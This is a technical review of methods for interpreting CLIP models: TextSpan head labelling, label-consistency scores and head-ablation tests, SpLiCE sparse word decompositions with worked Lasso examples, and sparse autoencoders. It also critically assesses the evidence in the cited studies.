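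The label "counting" is also uncertain. The list for head 10 of layer 23 mixes quantities ("Image with six subjects") with written numbers ("An image of the number 3"). Basile and colleagues found that this head responds strongly to a dataset of handwritten digits and one of house numbers, so it may respond to anything connected with numbers, including printed ones. The evidence of counting is better for head 4 of layer 20, where TextSpan chose sentences about a pair, a trio, five subjects and seven people. *From Weights to Concepts* analysed the same head with a different method, and the head's leading direction matched "two girls", "two combatants" and "two credit cards", which have only the number in common.

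Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why some heads have no clear role. The head may not correspond to any one property, the pool may lack the right sentences, or several heads may have a meaning only together. The algorithm may be another cause. Step 5 removes what the chosen sentences already cover, so a sentence similar to the first is unlikely to be chosen second. *From Weights to Concepts* tested this effect in a similar greedy method. Human readers prefer sets of related words, but the greedy method often picked unrelated ones, even when limited to five. Choosing the five words nearest to the direction gave coherent sets that reconstructed the direction poorly.

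The paper's own algorithm adds a bonus for candidates that resemble the words already chosen. This slightly reduces reconstruction accuracy but produces lists that a language model rated as more coherent. Because the bonus is partly responsible for that coherence, coherence no longer counts as evidence that the direction has a single meaning.

The same paper raises two other objections to TextSpan. The first is that a single list for a whole head is too coarse. Basile and colleagues labelled each head a second time, using only its first principal component. The sentences were almost the same as TextSpan's for some heads, including the letter head, but differed considerably for others, which suggests that the roles of those heads are spread over several components. Even the letter head, one of the clearest, contains something besides its main role, since its second component matched "A labyrinth"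 and "Photo taken in Monument Valley" as well as two more letters.

*From Weights to Concepts* avoids the problem by describing each direction within a head separately. It uses singular value decomposition to split the matrix that determines what the head writes into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength. Each output direction then gets its own short list of words. TextSpan's sentences for head 7 of layer 22 cover all four seasons, while the strongest direction in that head matched "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". When a vision-language model rated how well retrieved images fitted their descriptions, the descriptions of single directions did well, especially in the last layer. TextSpan's were coarser, even when it used the same vocabulary. We'd expect some of this difference, because matching images to one narrow direction is easier than matching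 them to a whole head.

The other objection is that TextSpan depends on a set of images, and a property that hardly varies among them won't appear in the list. Basile and colleagues compared the principal components of each head on ImageNet with those on 13 other datasets. Heads in the early layers had nearly the same components everywhere, but the similarity declined with depth. The "shades of grey" head, for instance, behaved very differently on a dataset of black-and-white sketches. TextSpan is used on these late layers, so anyone working with sketches or satellite images should rerun it on such images instead of relying on ImageNet labels. The weight-based method needs no images, but it can't show which of a head's directions the user's images activate.

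### Scoring how well the labels fit

Naming heads by eye is slow, and a reader can easily see a theme in five loosely related sentences. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, automated the naming and tried to measure its quality. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six models from OpenAI and OpenCLIP. They named five heads by hand and gave these examples to ChatGPT, which named the rest. From the names they computed two scores:

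- The entanglement score is the average frequency with which heads in a model share the same label. A score of zero means that every head has its own.
- The association score is the share of heads for which at least three sentences fit the label, as judged by the researchers.

*Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) replaced the manual judgement with the Concept Consistency Score (CCS), the number of a head's top five sentences that fit its label. Three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, judge each sentence, and a sentence counts only if all three agree that it fits. One of the researchers also judged 100 sentences from three models and agreed closely with the language models (Cohen's kappa above 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

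| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association (2024) | CCS of 3 or more (2025) | CCS of 5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.750 | 0.167 |
| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 | 0.626 | 0.229 |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.792 | 0.208 |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 | 0.771 | 0.271 |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.657 | 0.250 |
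| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 | 0.844 | 0.328 |

Both studies conclude that larger models are easier to interpret. The large models have the lowest entanglement, and the LAION-2B ViT-L-14 has the highest consistency on every measure. The evidence from OpenAI's models is weaker. Their association score hardly changes from ViT-B-32 to ViT-L-14, and the share of heads with a CCS of 3 or more is lowest in ViT-L-14.

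The association score and a CCS of at least 3 are supposed to measure the same thing, but their results differ widely. For the DataComp model, people found three fitting sentences for 14.5% of heads, while language models did so for 62.6%. The language models found five fitting sentences for 22.9% of heads, which is still higher than the manual figure for three. Agreement on 100 sentences can't account for such a large gap. The labels may have changed between the two studies, since ChatGPT wrote a new set.

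Many of the 2025 labels are so broad that almost any sentence fits them. Of the 21 heads in the LAION-2B ViT-L-14 that scored 5, four are labelled "Descriptions", "Descriptive" (twice) and "Visual". One of the two "Descriptive" heads is head 9 of layer 23. The top sentences that Gandelsman and colleagues published for this head include "ornate cathedral", "Image with a seagull" and "A clover", which share no obvious theme. The head still scored 5 because all of them are descriptive. The counting head that Gandelsman and colleagues found is not among the 21.

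Entanglement has a similar weakness, because it depends on how finely the labeller divides the properties. Ten or more heads in the same model share the label "Locations", but a labeller who separated countries from indoor scenes would report a lower score for the same network. Anyone who uses these scores should therefore first discard any label that would also fit sentences drawn at random from the pool.

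### What happens when consistent heads are removed

A head could have a consistent label even if the model hardly uses it. To test this, Madasu and colleagues set the attention weights of selected heads to zero, without retraining, and measured zero-shot accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, they compared heads with a CCS of 5 to heads with a CCS of 0 or 1.

| Model | Original accuracy | Without heads scoring 5 (number removed) | Without heads scoring 0 or 1 (number removed) |
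|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 65.08% | 56.07% (8) | 62.39% (4) |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 54.95% | 53.14% (11) | 53.72% (8) |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 68.22% | 51.70% (10) | 65.38% (4) |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 76.92% | 65.55% (13) | 72.51% (6) |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 78.28% | 75.66% (16) | 77.55% (11) |
| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 83.37% | 80.07% (21) | 83.25% (3) |

Removing the consistent heads lowered accuracy more in every model, but it also removed more heads, so the loss per head is a fairer comparison. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, accuracy fell by about 1.7 points per consistent head and 0.7 per inconsistent one. In the DataComp model, the loss was about 0.15 points per head for both groups. The pattern also fails on some other datasets. On CIFAR-10, removing 6 inconsistent heads from the LAION-2B ViT-B-16 lowered accuracy from 82.82% to 75.38%, while removing 13 consistent ones lowered it only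 to 78.91%. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, removing either group from the LAION-2B ViT-L-14 raised accuracy.

To control for the number of heads removed, Madasu and colleagues also removed equally many randomly chosen heads from outside the consistent group, averaging over five draws. The consistent heads still mattered more, both on three image datasets and in searches for videos that match a text. But they don't report matching the random heads by layer. Six of the ten consistent heads in OpenAI's ViT-B-16 are in the last layer, which has only 12 heads. A random draw from the remaining heads would contain far fewer from that layer, so some of the difference in effect may come from the heads' position rather than the consistency of their labels.

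Unlike mean-ablation, setting a head to zero also removes its average contribution, so accuracy can fall even if the head distinguishes nothing.

Removing heads by label is a stricter test. If a label is right, accuracy should fall on tasks that need the labelled property and stay the same on others. Madasu and colleagues removed the location heads from OpenAI's ViT-B-16 and tested it on Country-211, where the task is to identify the country where a photograph was taken. Accuracy fell from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. This is the study's best evidence that the labels are meaningful, particularly because the model has only one fully consistent head labelled "Locations" and two labelled "Settings".

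Labels for objects worked less well. Removing the object heads of a ViT-B-32 lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for location heads and 0.4 for colour heads. In ViT-L-14, removing the object heads lowered accuracy by less than one point. Either many heads share the information about objects, or the heads labelled as object heads aren't the ones that matter.

*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) reverses the procedure, so the user doesn't have to name heads. The user chooses a concept and a list of words for it, then measures how much of each head's variance those words explain. The heads with the highest share count as specialised in the concept. Since the user fixes the concept beforehand, a vague label can't inflate the score.

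They tried this on the language model Mistral-7B, replacing CLIP's text embeddings with the vectors the model uses to choose its output words. They flipped the sign of the outputs of the heads ranked highest for the concept of countries, then gave the model trivia questions. With 8 heads flipped, 0.8% of the total, performance dropped noticeably on questions whose answer was a country and declined more gradually on the rest. Flipping the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers, a control missing from the CLIP experiment, had no significant effect.

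The same approach should work for CLIP, with a list of sentences about one property as the pool. The list should be short because, as the worked example shows, any long list explains much of the variance of a head whose outputs vary in only 64 directions. A user should also compare the list's score with the scores of equally long lists about other properties.

### Consistent heads and social bias

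Madasu and colleagues also asked whether consistent heads contribute to social bias. They had the models search two sets of images of people using neutral descriptions of 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist". They measured bias with MaxSkew, which compares the most over-represented group's share of the top results with its expected share. A MaxSkew of zero means that no group is over-represented.

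On FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race, removing the consistent heads reduced gender skew in all six models. The reductions ranged from 0.13 (41.24 to 41.11) to 3.85 (43.02 to 39.17), and three were smaller than 0.5. Race skew fell in five models, most in OpenAI's ViT-B-16 (64.61 to 55.55), and rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L-14. On SocialCounterfactuals, a set of images that differ only in attributes such as race and gender, gender skew fell from 4.05 to 1.22 in OpenAI's ViT-B-32 but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 in its ViT-B-16.

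Madasu and colleagues conclude that the heads most important for performance are also the main source of bias. The experiment can't support the claim about bias, because the bias results include no comparison with randomly chosen or inconsistent heads. The ViT-B-16 whose race skew fell most also lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-100. A model that matches text to images less well will return a more random set of people for every occupation, and a random selection from a balanced dataset has little skew. To tell whether the skew fell because of which heads were removed or because the model became less accurate, researchers would have to remove other heads until accuracy fell by the same amount, and then compare the skew.

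## Writing one embedding as a short list of words with SpLiCE

SpLiCE describes the final embedding of a single image, whereas TextSpan describes an attention head. It finds a few words whose embeddings, weighted and added together, come close to the image's, such as "zebra" 0.09, "africa" 0.05 and "camels" 0.04. The method needs no training and uses only the encoder's output, so it works on ResNet versions of CLIP as well as on vision transformers.

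### When a short list can be right

A vector in the shared space need not be a sum of a few word embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues worked out conditions under which CLIP's image embeddings would be. They treat an image and its caption as products of the same hidden causes. One cause is a list of numbers ω, which gives the amount of every concept and contains no negative entries. The other, ε, covers everything that isn't meaning, such as the lighting of a photograph or the choice between two synonyms in a caption. A process *h* turns ω and ε into an image or a text, and CLIP's encoders, *f* for images and *g* for text, turn these into embeddings. The conditions are:

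- **Sparsity.** Only a few entries of ω are above zero for any image or caption.
- **Only meaning.** The encoders respond to ω and ignore ε.
- **Linearity.** The embedding is a linear function of ω, so the embedding of a mixture of concepts is the weighted sum of their separate embeddings.
- **Alignment.** An image and a text with the same ω have the same embedding.

Let *e*ᵢ stand for the case in which concept *i* is present in the amount 1 and nothing else is present. The proof is then one line:

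$$f(x^{\mathrm{img}}) = f(h^{\mathrm{img}}(\omega)) = \sum_i \omega_i\, f(h^{\mathrm{img}}(e_i)) = \sum_i \omega_i\, g(h^{\mathrm{txt}}(e_i)) = \sum_i \omega_i\, c_i$$

The first step drops ε because it doesn't affect the encoder's output. Linearity splits the embedding into one term per concept, and alignment replaces each image term with a text term. The last step assumes that a text containing only one concept is the word for that concept, so *c*ᵢ is that word's embedding. The sum has few terms because ω has few entries above zero, and its weights are the amounts of the concepts in the image.

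Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that CLIP meets these conditions exactly, and the modality gap alone violates the alignment condition. The proof shows only that a correct short list exists. Other short lists may fit the embedding just as well, and the solver cannot determine which one matches ω.

### How linear CLIP is

The proof relies mainly on linearity, which Bhalla and colleagues tested with the pasted pairs of images described earlier and with pairs of captions joined end to end.

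| Inputs | Weight of the first | Weight of the second | Cosine similarity with the real embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| MIT States images (objects in various conditions) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| MSCOCO captions | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The weights are all close to one half, although the first caption gets more weight than the second. The square of the cosine in the last column is the share of the embedding's squared length that the least-squares fit explains. For images this is 0.76², or about 58%. The other 42% comes from something that neither picture has on its own, perhaps the blank canvas, the layout or the smaller size of the objects.

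A cosine of 0.76 is far above what unrelated pictures would give. Two images from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, have an average similarity of about 0.3. If every pair among three pictures has that similarity, the best weighted sum of two of them has a cosine of only about 0.37 with the third. So CLIP is roughly linear when it combines whole scenes, but the weighted sum leaves a sizeable remainder. The word list for an image should leave one too, even with a perfect vocabulary.

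### Building the vocabulary

The words come from the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images used to train many CLIP-style models. Bhalla and colleagues removed not-safe-for-work captions and collected the most frequent single words and two-word phrases from the rest. An early version had only single words, so it could not express "butter chicken".

They removed near-duplicates from this collection so that no two entries had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also dropped any phrase whose embedding had a similarity above 0.9 to the average of its two words' embeddings, which left phrases whose meaning goes beyond their parts. From what remained, they took the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common phrases.

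The vocabulary has 15,000 entries, far more than the embedding's 512 dimensions. Earlier concept-based methods kept their lists small because a person can't read thousands of scores. SpLiCE can use a large vocabulary because the solver picks only a few entries for each image. Bhalla and colleagues cite research in which people best understood explanations with fewer than 32 concepts, and other research in which people described an object with at most about 20 properties.

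SpLiCE's word list is meant to be free of expert choices and not tied to any particular task. But selecting words by how often they appear in captions is also a choice, which favours what people write under pictures on the web, including brand names, photographic jargon and misspellings, and leaves out specialist terms.

### Centring the images and the words

To correct for the modality gap, SpLiCE subtracts the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average word embedding from each word embedding, then rescales each result to length 1. The image average comes from MSCOCO and the word average from the vocabulary. Before this step, image embeddings are similar to each other on average, as are caption embeddings, but the average similarity between an image and a caption is near zero. Afterward, the average similarity is near zero for all three kinds of pair.

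To find out what subtracting the image average removes, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed that average. The resulting words and phrases were "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post", which mostly concern photographs on the web. They conclude that the subtraction removes little besides information about the type of input.

Because of centring, the list describes how an image differs from the average MSCOCO photograph, so anything common in such photographs gets less weight. A collection of X-rays or satellite images has a different average. If a user keeps the MSCOCO average for X-rays, words for what all the X-rays have in common will probably appear in every list and leave less room for words that distinguish one X-ray from another.

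### The optimisation problem

Let *z* be the centred image embedding, *C* the matrix whose columns are the centred word embeddings, and *w* the weights. Ideally, SpLiCE would find the shortest list whose weighted sum has a cosine similarity with *z* above some threshold. Searching all combinations of 15,000 entries is infeasible, so it solves a simpler problem:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

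The first term is the squared distance between the weighted sum and the embedding. The second is the sum of the weights (the l1 norm), multiplied by twice the penalty λ. Statisticians call this problem the Lasso. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ gives a shorter list. The problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

The residual *z* − *Cw* is the part of the embedding that the list does not explain. At the solution, every word on the list has a dot product of exactly λ with the residual, and every other word has a dot product of at most λ. The penalty therefore acts as a threshold, and the list is empty if no word in the vocabulary has a dot product above λ with *z*.

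Bhalla and colleagues used a standard Lasso solver and also wrote a faster one that handles 1,024 images at a time on a GPU. In each round, the faster solver fits the embedding while ignoring the penalty, then subtracts a constant from every weight and sets negative weights to zero. It usually converges in fewer than 1,000 rounds and is about as accurate as the standard solver.

To rebuild an embedding from the list, SpLiCE adds the image average back to *Cw* and scales the result to length 1.

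### A worked example

Suppose the shared space has two dimensions and the centred embedding of a photograph is *z* = (0.8, 0.6). The vocabulary contains "dog" at (1, 0) and "beach" at (0, 1), and λ is 0.2. The quantity to minimise is

$$(w_{\mathrm{dog}} - 0.8)^2 + (w_{\mathrm{beach}} - 0.6)^2 + 0.4\,(w_{\mathrm{dog}} + w_{\mathrm{beach}})$$

Setting the derivative for "dog" to zero gives 2(*w* − 0.8) + 0.4 = 0, so its weight is 0.6. The same calculation gives "beach" a weight of 0.4. Each weight is the word's dot product with the image minus the penalty.

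Now suppose the vocabulary also contains "seaside" at (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine similarity with "beach" is 0.8, low enough that the pruning keeps it. The last addition is the phrase "dog on beach" at (0.8, 0.6), the same position as the photograph.

| Vocabulary | List | Weighted sum | Cosine with *z* | Value minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", "beach" | "dog" 0.6, "beach" 0.4 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.998 | 0.48 |
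| with "seaside" | "seaside" 0.625, "dog" 0.225 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.999 | 0.39 |
| with "dog on beach" | "dog on beach" 0.8 | (0.64, 0.48) | 1 | 0.36 |

All three lists describe the same photograph and rebuild its embedding almost perfectly. Adding "seaside" removes "beach" from the list and cuts the weight of "dog" from 0.6 to 0.225, because "seaside" lies partly in the direction of "dog" and supplies part of that component. Once the phrase is available, it replaces all the other words, since one weight of 0.8 has a smaller penalty than two weights adding up to 1.

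The pruning rules are partly meant to prevent the last case. The average of "dog" and "beach" points in the direction (0.71, 0.71). Its cosine similarity with "dog on beach" is 0.99, so a rule with a limit of 0.9 would discard the phrase. The rules do not prevent the "seaside" case.

The example also shows why we shouldn't read the weights as proportions. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both words, so a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6 becomes 0.6 to 0.4. The distortion is larger when the dot products are just above the penalty, as they usually are for real images. With λ at 0.2, two perpendicular words with dot products of 0.30 and 0.25 would get weights of 0.10 and 0.05, so one concept would look twice as strong as the other.

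Sparse recovery, the branch of mathematics that studies such problems, does little to rule out other lists that are just as short. One standard guarantee covers a combination of *k* vectors only if *k* is less than ½(1 + 1/*m*), where *m* is the largest cosine similarity between any two vectors in the vocabulary. Even if *m* were only 0.5, the guarantee would cover only single-word lists. A longer list can still be right, but the guarantee doesn't exclude an equally short alternative.

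Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) ran into this problem in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, where they applied SpLiCE to text embeddings. Prompt learning replaces the words around a class name, such as "A photo of a", with vectors trained to improve accuracy. When they decomposed each class's text embedding before and after training, on average only 1.6 of the top ten words stayed in the top ten. For satellite images of cropland, "farmland" and "crops" fell below rank 100, while "defend" and "baseman" rose into the top ten. "Baseman" also rose for a class of lined textures, so it probably describes neither class. Kamiya and colleagues note that correlated words can replace one another in the solution, so some of the turnover may come from the decomposition rather than the training.

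### What real lists look like

Bhalla and colleagues published lists for six MSCOCO photographs. Each list had between 7 and 20 entries, of which they printed about seven. The weights are rarely above 0.1.

| Human caption (shortened) | Top entries |
|---|---|
| A man skiing in a snowy field | "powder" 0.08, "snowboard" 0.07, "skiing" 0.07, "slopes" 0.06 |
| A sad-faced orange with a knife in it | "vitamin c" 0.10, "oranges" 0.08, "fresh orange" 0.06, "unhappy" 0.04, "depression" 0.04 |
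| An adult with an orange umbrella | "red umbrella" 0.07, "umbrella" 0.06, "woman walks" 0.03, "businessman" 0.03 |
| A statue of a cow under a sign | "wedding sign" 0.06, "cow" 0.04, "shop logo" 0.04, "sweets" 0.04 |

Each list gives the gist of its photograph, but the details are less reliable. The umbrella is orange in the caption but red in the top entry, and the list describes the only person in the caption as both a woman and a businessman. The fruit in the second photograph is split across three entries with a combined weight of 0.24, so the weights of related words should be added up before ranking an image's themes.

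Bhalla and colleagues infer from the cow photograph that CLIP prioritizes text in images over objects, because the list reflects the writing on the sign. A single list is weak evidence for this, since "cow" has a weight close to that of the top entry, and the order of such similar weights could change with the vocabulary.

Averaging the lists of many images gives steadier results, because accidental words differ from image to image. For ImageNet's monarch butterflies, the average list contained "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the class's validation images. The average for digital clocks included "lcd display" and "countdown", which set them apart from clocks with hands. Averages can also mislead, as with kimonos, where "doll" was the seventh most common entry although every photograph in the class showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues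 suggest that CLIP, or the captions in its training data, associates dolls with kimonos.

### Accuracy and reconstruction

Researchers usually measure a list's faithfulness by the zero-shot accuracy of the embedding rebuilt from it. Bhalla and colleagues tested lists of 20 to 35 concepts for embeddings from an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 on four datasets.

| Dataset | Original embeddings | Rebuilt from 20–35 concepts |
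|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 (ten object classes) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC 2007 (everyday objects) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The SpLiCE paper calls the loss in accuracy minor, which is fair for scenes and STL10 but less so for VOC 2007, where it is nine points. With 512 concepts per image, accuracy matched that of the original embeddings on ImageNet (0.552) and slightly exceeded it on CIFAR-100 (0.768 against 0.750). But the embedding also has 512 dimensions, and a weighted sum of any 512 independent vectors can match any embedding if the weights can be positive or negative, so we learn little about words from this result.

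Searching for images by caption is a harder test than choosing among class names, because it requires finer details, such as those that distinguish one street scene from another. In sets of 1,024 MSCOCO images, using embeddings rebuilt from about 50 concepts lowered recall by about 15%.

Linear probe scores, on the other hand, hardly changed. On MIT States, a probe trained on the original embeddings scored 0.883 both on them and on embeddings rebuilt from only four concepts. Because four words did as well as the whole embedding, this test is a poor measure of how much of the embedding the words capture.

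The second measure is the cosine similarity between the rebuilt embedding and the original, and SpLiCE did poorly on it. Bhalla and colleagues compared their vocabulary with 15,000 random vectors. Embeddings rebuilt from the words gave much higher zero-shot accuracy, but their cosine similarity to the originals was often no better than that of embeddings rebuilt from the random vectors.

### Why the words rebuild the embedding poorly

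Bhalla and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP not meeting the condition that it encodes only meaning. They believe it also encodes non-semantic "noise" that the words can't express, and that this noise lowers the cosine similarity without affecting classification.

Their own lists don't fit this explanation well. Their model treats lighting and camera orientation as non-semantic, yet the list for a photograph of a foal includes "blackandwhite bw", and the list for the stabbed orange includes "macro shot". CLIP does encode such properties, as they say, but the vocabulary has words for at least some of them. At least three other causes would produce the same results.

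**Random vectors do well at reconstruction.** In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and a given embedding averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.044. The best 30 of 15,000 random vectors have an average similarity of about 0.14, more than three standard deviations above zero. If we add these 30 together as unit vectors, their components along the embedding sum to 4.2, while their perpendicular components mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 5.4. The cosine similarity between the sum and the embedding is 4.2 / √(4.2² + 5.4²), or about 0.61. The random vocabulary is therefore a strong baseline on this measure, though its vectors mean nothing. Words cluster around common topics, so 15,000 of them cover fewer separate directions than 15,000 random vectors. This offsets some of the advantage words get from pointing in directions along which images vary.

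Adding back the image average narrows the difference further. If MSCOCO images have an average similarity of 0.3 with one another, their average embedding has a length of about √0.3, or 0.55, which is also its approximate cosine similarity with a typical image. An empty word list would therefore score about 0.55 with any vocabulary, because the rebuilt embedding would be the image average.

Subtracting each modality's average embedding centers the image and text embeddings on the same point, but it doesn't give the two clouds the same shape. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most directions in the shared space are active mainly for images or mainly for text, so some of the variation among images may have no counterpart among words. An early version of Bhalla and colleagues' experiments supports this. They used an algorithm to learn one set of 10,000 directions from images and another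 from captions. The image set reconstructed image embeddings better, while the caption set gave better zero-shot accuracy when lists were short.

This second cause also explains why zero-shot classification still works. An error in the reconstruction changes the zero-shot scores only if it has a component along the class names' embeddings, and the vocabulary should cover those directions well because it comes from the same text encoder. Zero-shot accuracy therefore can't show that the missing part is noise, since a meaningful property perpendicular to all the class names wouldn't affect the scores either. We have reason to think some of the missing part is meaningful, because linear probes separate classes that zero-shot classification confuses.

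**The vocabulary may lack the right concepts.** *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error of any method with a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the embeddings are exact combinations of *k* true concepts, and let δ be the smallest distance between those concepts and any weighted sum of the vocabulary. The total error is then at least δ multiplied by a number that measures how strongly the least prominent combination of concepts appears in the data. If the vocabulary misses a true concept, so that δ is above zero, no choice of weights can remove the error.

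The theorem is correct but probably has little bearing on SpLiCE. It allows sums of all the words, with positive or negative weights. The embeddings of 15,000 words almost certainly span all 512 dimensions, so such sums can produce any concept, and δ and the bound are both zero. SpLiCE's error comes from limiting the length of the list and banning negative weights. The practical worry behind the theorem remains, because approximating a concept without its own word takes several other words, and each must improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Zhao and colleagues also found that directions learned from the images rebuild ImageNet embeddings much better than SpLiCE does with a comparable number of concepts.

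A linear probe trained on the residual would help determine whether it is noise or contains meaning that the words leave out. If the probe could recognise objects, actions or settings, the residual would contain more than noise.

### Choosing the penalty

The penalty sets the length of the list. Bhalla and colleagues aimed for 5 to 20 concepts per image, which required a penalty λ of about 0.2 to 0.3 on most datasets. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026), in *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, aimed for the same range with location encoders, networks that turn a latitude and longitude into an embedding. They needed a lower penalty for two of their four encoders to get lists of similar length. Kamiya and colleagues instead chose a penalty so low that the list rebuilt the embedding almost exactly.

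| Embeddings | Penalty | Average concepts per list | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations, GeoCLIP and SatCLIP encoders | 0.25 | 8–9 | 0.36–0.46 |
| Locations, Climplicit and CSP-fMoW encoders | 0.175 | 9–15 | 0.30–0.44 |
| Learned prompts | 0.01 | about 450 | 0.98 |

Neither approach solves the problem. Similarities well above zero are not enough to show that a reconstruction is reasonable, as Betti and colleagues consider theirs to be. Their vocabulary has 2,000 words, and by the calculation above, adding up the best 9 of 2,000 random vectors would reach a similarity of about 0.37 in 512 dimensions. A list of 450 words is too long to read, as Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge, so they display only the top ten. They also note that a cosine of 0.98 for the full list doesn't establish that those ten are stable or represent the prompt faithfully.

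A single penalty also gives lists of different lengths. In the location study, the standard deviation of list length was between about 3 and 7 concepts. A short list may mean that the input is simple, or that the vocabulary has no good words for it. The residual helps to tell these apart because it will be large in the second case.

A sensible way to choose the penalty is to try several on a sample of images from the intended use, plot accuracy and cosine similarity against list length, and pick the shortest list that keeps the predictions the user cares about. If the explanation will show only the top seven words, the user should rebuild the embedding from those seven and test that. It also helps to rerun the solver without the top word in the vocabulary. If a near-synonym replaces it and the rest of the list stays the same, the theme is probably real, even if the exact word is arbitrary.

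### Which design choices matter

Bhalla and colleagues removed one feature of SpLiCE at a time and measured zero-shot accuracy and cosine similarity on CIFAR-100, and how well the lists matched human captions on MSCOCO. To compare a list with a caption, they embedded each word of the caption, apart from function words such as "the", and computed the Hausdorff distance between the caption's words and the list's. This distance is small only if every word in each set has a close neighbour in the other.

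- **Centring.** Without it, all three measures got worse.
- **Positive weights.** Allowing negative weights improved the cosine similarity slightly but made the lists match the captions less well. The ban on negative weights is therefore not the main reason for the poor reconstruction.
- **The vocabulary.** Replacing the LAION words with a list of concepts that a language model had written for earlier methods considerably lowered both accuracy and cosine similarity.

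The caption test is biased against negative weights. After centring, a negative weight on "people" could reasonably mean that an image has fewer people than the average photograph. But people rarely mention in a caption what a picture lacks, so the test would count even a correct negative concept as a mismatch. Bhalla and colleagues separately argue for positive weights on the grounds that most concepts have no meaningful opposite.

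The number of words in the vocabulary matters more than their source. A vocabulary of the 10,000 most common words in MSCOCO captions performed almost exactly like one of 10,000 words from LAION. Cutting either to 5,000 words left the cosine similarity unchanged but lowered zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100. The unchanged similarity fits the calculation for random vectors, in which vocabulary size has only a weak effect on reconstruction. Accuracy can still fall because a missing word can easily leave a class without its best description.

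### When the class names are missing

This effect is clearest on ImageNet, where SpLiCE's accuracy fell further below CLIP's than on the other datasets. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the many classes that one or two common words can't describe, such as "red-breasted merganser" and "American Staffordshire terrier". SpLiCE can sometimes describe a class without its name. Its average list for curly-coated retrievers began with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", a good description of a black retriever with curly fur. Such a description may be more useful to a reader than the name, but it is risky for classification, because an embedding rebuilt from "poodle" and "retriever dog" may end up closer to poodles or another retriever breed than to the right one.

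Adding the ImageNet class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly, but it also makes the test easier, because the answer itself can now be one of the chosen words. The explanation may also become less informative. If the name of a breed matches the image well enough, it can replace the words for its fur, colour and shape, just as "dog on beach" replaced "dog" and "beach". Leaving the class names out is better for finding out which visual properties an embedding contains, while adding them is better if the rebuilt embeddings need to classify well. Classifying well in a specialised field will probably require adding the field's own terms too.

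## Choosing between a fixed word list and learned directions

TextSpan and SpLiCE describe CLIP with texts chosen beforehand. Anyone can read the result, but content without a matching entry is described by the closest words available. The alternative is to learn directions from the embeddings and name them afterwards. Learned directions usually reconstruct embeddings more accurately, as Zhao and colleagues found in their comparison with SpLiCE. But naming them is a separate step, which can go wrong even if the directions are good.

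### Learning directions first and naming them second

The usual tool for learning directions is a sparse autoencoder. For an embedding *x*, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x-b_0)+b\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_0$$

The vector *z* contains one number per feature, called its activation. TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each column of the matrix *W*dec is the direction of one feature, and *x̂* is the rebuilt embedding. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets *b* and *b*₀ to make *x̂* as close to *x* as possible. The columns of *W*dec correspond to the word embeddings in SpLiCE, and the first matrix replaces SpLiCE's solver.

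Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/16. Each had 8,192 features, and at most 32 could be active for one input.

*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to name learned features. The text encoder embeds a large vocabulary, and each feature gets the word or phrase whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the feature's direction. People can then interpret the weights of a simple classifier that takes the named features as inputs.

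The earlier photograph, with the centred embedding (0.8, 0.6), shows how the two approaches can fail differently. The vocabulary contains only "dog" at (1, 0) and "beach" at (0, 1). Suppose that an autoencoder has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) because many training images lie near it, and that an explanation may use only one direction.

| Explanation | Direction | Cosine with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
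| Best word from the fixed list, "dog" | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Learned feature | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Nearest word to the learned feature, "beach" | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

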